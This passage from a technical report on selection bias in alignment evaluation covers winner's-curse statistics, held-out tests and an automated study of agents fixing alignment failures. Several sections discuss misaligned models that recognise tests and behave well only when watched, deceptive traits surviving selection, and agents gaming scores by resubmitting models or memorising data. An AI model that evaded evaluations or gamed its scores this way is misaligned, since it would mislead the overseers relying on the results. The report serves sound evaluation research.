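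The calculation also treats candidates as independent, but eight candidates from one alignment strategy may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, a strategy's candidates are either all aligned or all misaligned. If the strategy starts with a 10% chance of working and at least one of its eight candidates passes, that chance rises only to 16%, because a bad strategy has eight chances to produce a false pass.

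In this case, the number of passes is far more informative than a single pass. A good strategy produces about seven passes out of eight and a bad one about one, so a lone pass is almost certainly a misaligned model that the test missed. The developer should therefore test all eight candidates instead of stopping at the first pass. This holds only if the test's errors are independent. If misaligned candidates from one strategy all fool the test in the same way, eight results give little more information than one.

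A third difficulty arises when the developer keeps the highest scorer rather than any model that passes. Suppose that 10% of models are aligned and pass a safety gate, 1% are misaligned but score almost perfectly because they recognise the test, and the rest fail. If the developer tests models one at a time and keeps the first to pass, that model is aligned 91% of the time, however many the developer has to test. If the developer instead trains a pool of models and keeps the one with the highest safety score, a model that recognises the test is chosen whenever the pool contains one. Provided at least one model passes, the chosen model is aligned 87% of the time with a pool of eight, but only 53% of the time with a pool of 64.

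According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), keeping the highest-scoring of a model's responses reduces misalignment if misaligned responses become rarer as the score rises, and increases it if they become more common.

MacDermott acknowledges that developers use past scores to decide what to try next, rather than choosing ideas at random, and usually push the score as high as they can. MacDermott still considers this much closer to trying ideas at random than to training, and notes that overfitting to validation data has been a far smaller problem in practice.

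Dropping a dataset after several models trained on it fail can raise the share of aligned models, but adding examples that resemble the failed questions may only help misaligned models pass. ReSI does some of both, since a failure at a gate triggers a change in the training data or settings, and a failed model can be the starting point for more training. The more closely each change follows the test results, the less the 50% calculation applies.

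### When training on the test is better

A reply to MacDermott argues that keeping the test out of training isn't always better. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1.

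Training on the test can change both parts. It usually lowers the ratio, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. It gives a better result if the product of the two is higher than without it. The table adds some invented cases to MacDermott's:

| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Ratio | Aligned after a pass | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
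| Only to reject models | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| In training, with some benefit | 30% | 3 | 56% | 2.1 |
| In training, with a large benefit | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |

If training on the test makes every model pass, the test can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Training on it is then worthwhile only if more than half of the models become aligned. But a developer who can do only one run has to use whatever model it produces, so even raising the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 20% would justify training on the test.

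The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case rejecting the models that fail does harm. Suppose a test gives higher scores to models that report fewer of their own mistakes. A mostly aligned model reports its mistakes and fails, while a dishonest one hides them and passes. The developer would do better to keep the first model it trained, whatever its score.

The reply argues, without measuring this, that training on a test is likely to help most early on, when a model can't yet evade the test and its values may still be forming. The research group FAR found that training against lie detectors can lead to either honesty or evasion, so a developer can't assume which one a given set-up will produce. The reply also recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to identify bad training ideas, not only to reject finished models.

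### A simulation of repeated selection

MacDermott's example covers a single choice, while Eicher (2026) simulated many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", not a language model. Each belief has a numerical true value to the world and a numerical effect on an alignment test score. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but it raises the score.

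In each generation, models with higher scores are more likely to have copies in the next one. A parameter β sets how strongly the score matters. In the simplest version, Eicher drew the two numbers from bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. Deceptive beliefs ended up at 35% on average when ρ was 0 and at 0% when ρ was 1. The final test score was about 0.4 in both cases, while the average true value ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, so a developer looking only at the scores couldn't have told a good outcome from a bad one.

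In another version, beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. The benign and deceptive groups raised the test score by the same amount on average. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of that rise may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the other groups that happened to have a negative value and a positive score.

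Copying alone can only spread beliefs that are already present. Eicher also let beliefs change at random between generations, as a rough equivalent of fine-tuning, and this raised scores under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. With these changes, the average true value was slightly lower under the strongest selection (−0.083) than under the weakest (−0.058).

Eicher then tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, lowered the true value by 0.06. Making the test score track true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with random changes reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised the true value by 0.12, with no clear change in the test score.

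These results depend on simple assumptions. In the simulation, beliefs don't affect one another, and the remedy of improving the test directly raises the correlation between score and value, which a real developer can't do at will. Eicher also didn't test the remedies in pairs, so the results don't show which parts of the combination are necessary. The simulation supports the point that repeated selection preserves whatever the test fails to penalise, but its percentages don't predict how often this will happen in real models.

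### Models that recognise the test

All these methods rely on a model behaving on the test much as it does in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real conversations or coding sessions and asked where each one came from. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

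The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it studied became less willing to start a war when told that they were being tested for alignment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that almost never misbehaved on tests, but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising them. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling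 that response are separate abilities.

If half of the misaligned models in MacDermott's example recognised the test and behaved well on it, the pass rate for misaligned models would rise from 10% to 55%. By the odds formula, the chance that a passing model is aligned would then fall from 50% to 15%. Recognising the test can also make an aligned model look worse, for example if it takes a harmful-looking action because it believes that nothing in the simulation is real.

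*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point formally. If two models behave identically throughout an evaluation, the results can't show that one of them would behave differently elsewhere. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation acted on this concern by declining to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model's frequent mentions of being tested had made the results unreliable.

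More realistic tests should help, but Souly and colleagues think models may inevitably recognise some tests. Many of the risks that alignment evaluations cover arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model could suspect a test from the task alone. A developer can at least measure how much a known cue matters by running the same safety questions with and without a statement that they are a test. If a candidate's score rises sharply with the statement, its safety rank probably depends partly on how well it recognises tests.

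## Testing the winner on evaluations kept back

A developer who wants a fair score for the winner needs questions that played no part in choosing it. If several candidates have close scores, three sets of evaluations are useful. The developer scores every candidate on a ranking evaluation, then uses a run-off evaluation with new questions to choose among the few leaders. Only the winner is scored on the final test, and the developer makes no choice based on the result.

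### Why the run-off score is also too high

In the invented pipeline, four SFT candidates tied for first place. Suppose the developer tests them on 500 new questions as a run-off, then tests the run-off winner on another 500:

| Ranking evaluation | Run-off | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| 362 | 351 | – |
| 359 | 358 | 352 |
| 356 | 349 | – |
| 352 | 346 | – |

The developer keeps the candidate that passed 358 run-off questions. Its score of 71.6% is 1.4 points above the average of the four. But if all four were equally good and each had its own noise of 0.95 points, the best of them would still lead the average by 1.03 × 0.95, or about 1 point. The run-off therefore has its own winner's curse, which is smaller because the run-off compares fewer candidates. The final test score of 70.4% has no such bias, although it has a standard error of 2 points.

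The candidate that led the original ranking scored 351 on the 500 run-off questions. That score is unbiased too, because the candidate's original lead didn't depend on those questions. The run-off winner's score is inflated, because it was chosen for its answers to the same questions.

Calling something a test set therefore doesn't make its scores unbiased. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who tunes a simple classifier on validation data and measures its error on a test set. The researcher then tunes a neural network the same way and chooses it because it does better on the same test set. The network's score on that test set is now biased because the researcher used it to make the choice. This happens even if nobody trains a model on the test set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for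 Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same bias in choosing among instructions for a model whose weights never change.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that researchers who refit a model after selecting it need another untouched set to test the new version. The same applies if a developer averages the weights of the winner and the runner-up. The guide also warns about small test sets. If only one of a set's 18 cases is positive, a model can score 94%, but that score shows very little about how well it detects positives. A final test of 500 questions has the same weakness if only five of them concern a behaviour the developer cares about.

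A developer can measure the bias without training anything. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits a pool of questions in half, chooses a checkpoint on one half and scores it on both. If the checkpoint's gain is larger on the half used to choose it, the paper calls the difference "same-item optimism".

Splitting one evaluation into parts removes luck but not proxy error, so the final test should come from a different source or use a different format.

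### An example with 1,601 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used all three kinds of evaluation in an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to fix ten alignment failures in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

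Each agent read earlier results and the research literature, then proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any scores. A monitoring model checked that the code didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. In this report's terms, each method is an alignment strategy that produces one candidate.

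| Failure | Behaviour | Methods tried | Share of gap closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | 163 | 82% |
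| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the content | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 188 | 39% |

The ranking evaluation for each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, and it used the geometric mean of these shares as the ranking score. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

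The program also checked capabilities, disqualifying a method if the trained model was clearly worse than the untrained one on samples of MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which the operating system prevented the agents from reading. For deception, the ranking used three parts of the MASK honesty test, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench, a separate dataset. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested the model as an agent using tools. Other hidden benchmarks were closer to the ranking ones. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a benchmark that the ranking also used, and this overlap offers less protection against proxy error.

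The final test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor, inventing scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talking to the target model for one, three or five turns. It also acted as the judge, rating the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

The researchers took the leading methods on each leaderboard, picked the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark, and audited it with Petri as the final test.

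### What the hidden benchmark and the audits found

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose the method by its leaderboard score rather than its hidden benchmark score, so this result is free of selection bias. If the methods had no effect, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 times. In the Petri audits, the chosen method was safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation.

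The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents worked on. This is slightly weaker evidence, because the researchers scored the larger models on the same hidden benchmark used to select the methods.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher place on the leaderboard led to a safer model. For two failures, they ran 100 three-turn audits on each of four methods from different points in the ranking. The table gives the average Petri scores:

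| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking produced nearly all the safety gain. On deception, the winner was no better than the median method. The researchers treat this as an open question, since they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The better half of the methods may have been about equally good, or the winners' extra points on the benchmarks may not have carried over to conversations. In either case, beating the median by a wide margin on the leaderboard was weak evidence of a safer model.

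### Ranking on a single benchmark

The researchers also tested what happens when the ranking uses only one benchmark. In one such run, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark whose scores the agents saw. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, so it made the model worse on one and barely changed it on the other.

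They then ran a larger experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, which trained and scored 453 methods in total. Each team ranked its methods on a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. On its own team's benchmark, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. When the researchers scored each team's winner on the three measures the team had not optimised for, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

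Part of the problem was that refusing more requests raises a jailbreak score. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate gate against excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One method made the model answer only 6% of harmless requests, although the gate required 58%. Using several benchmarks makes this kind of specialisation harder, because a method must improve scores on all of them to get a high geometric mean.

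### Limits of the study

The winner's score for each failure is the highest of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues say that this biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their noise were independent, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. This bias favours the agents in the comparison with 28 human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas across seven failures, or about four per failure. The top score among four equally good ideas would be only about one standard error too high. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

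The capability gate could detect only large losses, because it rejected a model only if the model's 95% interval on a test lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 IFEval prompts, a model that passes 70% of them has an interval of about ±6.4 points, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the smallest detectable drop at roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed the gate, although their IFEval scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

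A paired comparison would have caught more drops. Suppose the untrained model passes 140 of the 200 prompts, the trained model passes 118, and they disagree on 50. The drop of 11 points has a paired standard error of 3.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The models' separate intervals still overlap, so the trained model would pass the gate.

Ranking also tends to favour models that barely pass a gate. In a later run, agents worked on ten safety problems at once in Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, and scored 227 versions. All 12 rejected versions that outscored the winner failed the gate against excessive refusal, and the four highest-scoring also failed a maths gate. The winner passed that gate by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. A developer should therefore repeat the gate tests on the winner with new questions.

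A monitoring model flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported winner. Repeated scoring is useful if the developer averages the results, but keeping only the highest score adds another winner's curse. The evaluator could prevent this by recognising weights it has already scored and returning the average of their scores.

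Agents can distort the ranking more when they can read the questions it is based on. In every run in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two coding agents memorised the rows of data that determined its score, while the other avoided such shortcuts even when they would have helped. The agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) had instructions to maximise their validation score at all costs, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

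Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model closer to a commercial product. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one that passed the gates closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

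This experiment ranked the candidates by their Petri scores, so it had no separate final test. The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores, so a new audit would probably give a somewhat lower figure. The score also covers only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could be the next step in a staged pipeline.

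### More questions, fewer candidates or a run-off

A final test corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the choice. The table compares four ways to choose at one stage of the invented pipeline. It assumes a true spread of 1 point among the candidates and 0.95 points of noise in each candidate's score on 500 shared questions. The true gain is how much better the winner is, on average, than a candidate picked at random.

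| Method | Training runs | Answers to mark | True gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates, 500 questions | 8 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 candidates, 500 questions | 4 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 candidates, 2,000 questions | 8 | 16,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 candidates, 500 questions, then the top 4 on 500 more | 8 | 6,000 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Training fewer candidates saves compute but reduces the true gain by about the same proportion as the overstatement. It is a better option when a few candidates may have very large proxy errors.

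More questions improve both columns. They are worth adding when marking answers takes few resources compared with training, as is usually the case in fine-tuning. When evaluation uses up most of the budget, fewer questions can give better results. In *RoboPhD* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve other agents, the prompt-improving tool GEPA had a fixed evaluation budget. It could try about 7 candidates with 200 validation questions and about 13 with 100. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons.

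Re-scoring the finalists takes less compute than testing every candidate on more questions. If the developer chooses by the combined score on both sets of questions, the result is nearly as good as testing all eight candidates on 1,000 questions, because the candidate that would win on all 1,000 is rarely in the bottom half after the first 500. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a similar method for aerospace control problems, running the top few configurations again with new random seeds.

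### Fresh questions at every stage

When a developer reuses the ranking questions, luck from one stage can carry over into the next. Hu and Tang's formula for the overstatement includes a term for the error that all the candidates in a round share, and this term averages zero on a fresh selection set. The developer still needs a final test, because fresh questions don't remove the winner's curse from the current choice.

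The main drawback is having to write or collect more questions. For three stages with a run-off in each, the invented pipeline would need 1,500 ranking questions, 1,500 run-off questions and 500 for the final test, instead of 500 in total. One set of questions may also be harder than another, so the developer has to score the previous winner on the new set to see whether a stage helped. With four finalists in each run-off, the number of answers to mark rises from 12,000 to 19,500.

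The developer should run the final test once, on the finished assistant. If they run it after every stage and repeat any stage that looks bad, the test becomes part of the selection process.

### Requiring a minimum lead

A minimum margin makes the developer less likely to replace a good model with a worse one. If a new candidate is truly worse than the current model by one standard error of the difference between their scores, it will still score higher about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that, when this happens, its score is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. If the developer requires a lead of two standard errors, the worse candidate will win about once in 700 tries.

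Requiring a lead of two standard errors also makes the developer reject real improvements. If two models disagree on 45 of 500 questions, two standard errors is 2.7 points. A new model that is truly 1 point better would show a lead that large only about one time in ten. This helps explain why stricter acceptance rules did no better than the ordinary rule over full runs of repeated selection.

The margin is most useful when switching models is expensive, or when the developer wants to claim publicly that one model is better. The aerospace study ran its baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It accepted a new configuration only if it led by at least two standard deviations on average and met the safety limits with every seed. If the candidates are all new and equally easy to adopt, the developer can pick the top scorer.

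### Statistical correction after an adaptive search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang et al., May 2026) describes a statistical correction to the score after a search for better instructions or programs for a fixed model. The search must first finish and leave a fixed shortlist. The method also needs a pool of questions that the search didn't use.

The method splits this pool into two halves at random. It uses scores on one half to weight the shortlisted versions, giving higher weights to those that score better. It then combines those weights with scores on the other half to estimate performance. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. To get a confidence interval, it gives the questions random weights 2,000 times and measures how much the estimate would vary. This calculation accounts for each question's effect on both the scores and the version weights.

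Zhang and colleagues simulated shortlists of equally good versions tested on 500 questions. As the shortlist grew from 1 version to 50, the average error in the winner's score rose from −0.1 to +4.3 points. With 50 versions, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The evidence from real models is harder to interpret. The researchers tested 11 open models on maths and law questions with two search tools, and the winner's reported score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a version from the shortlist at random, slightly favouring the better ones. At the setting they used, a version that scores 10 points higher is only about 10% more likely to be picked. The reference is therefore close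 to the average score of the whole shortlist, and the best version should beat it even without luck.

When the researchers compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate had an average error of 0.24. This check treats the observed questions as the only ones that exist, so it counts luck on those questions as quality. The winner's score is probably too high by more than 0.22 points.

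For a developer who will release one model, scoring that model on a final test is simpler than applying the correction and directly measures the performance of the model being released. The correction is more useful for comparing whole search procedures. Its guarantees apply only to a fixed shortlist, not to a search that keeps generating new versions in response to the scores.

If there are too few questions for a separate final test, the developer can split the same questions repeatedly. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, choosing the best version on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half gave an average error of 1.28 points. Averaging over ten random splits reduced the error to 0.56. Because different splits can produce different winners, this average estimates how well the selection rule works, not the score of one particular model.

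### Hands-on testing and reporting the count

People who talk to a model can notice problems that no benchmark covers, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But their time is expensive, and a small number of conversations will miss rare problems. A problem that appears in 5% of conversations has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 conversations. One that appears in 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance, and the tester still has to recognise it.

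People can also check the evaluations by hand. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model answers. This takes little effort and can reveal a marking program that rejects correct answers or a question that doesn't measure the intended behaviour.

Publishing the number of candidates takes almost no effort and helps readers judge how much luck might have raised the top score. Chen and colleagues give the number of methods for each failure next to the winner's score. These counts add up to 1,660, but the paper gives a total of 1,601, so it also helps to define what counts as a candidate. A useful count includes failed runs, intermediate checkpoints and repeated scorings of the same model. Readers can't use the count alone to correct the top score exactly, because they also need to know how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates differ.

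### Checklist

1. Before training, set aside questions for ranking, for the run-off and for the final test. Take the final test from a different source or use a different format.
2. Write down the gates, the rule for combining scores and the margin that counts as a tie.
3. Record every candidate, including failed runs and checkpoints.
4. Rank all the candidates on the same questions, and use paired comparisons for the gates.
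5. Test the tied leaders on the run-off questions, repeat the gate tests on new questions, and choose by the combined scores.
6. Have people talk to the chosen model and the runner-up. If they find a serious problem, change the choice now.
7. At the next stage, rank on new questions and include the current model.
8. After the last stage, freeze the weights and run the final test once.
9. Report the final test score with its standard error and the number of candidates tried.
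10. If the result leads to a different choice or more training, collect a new final test.
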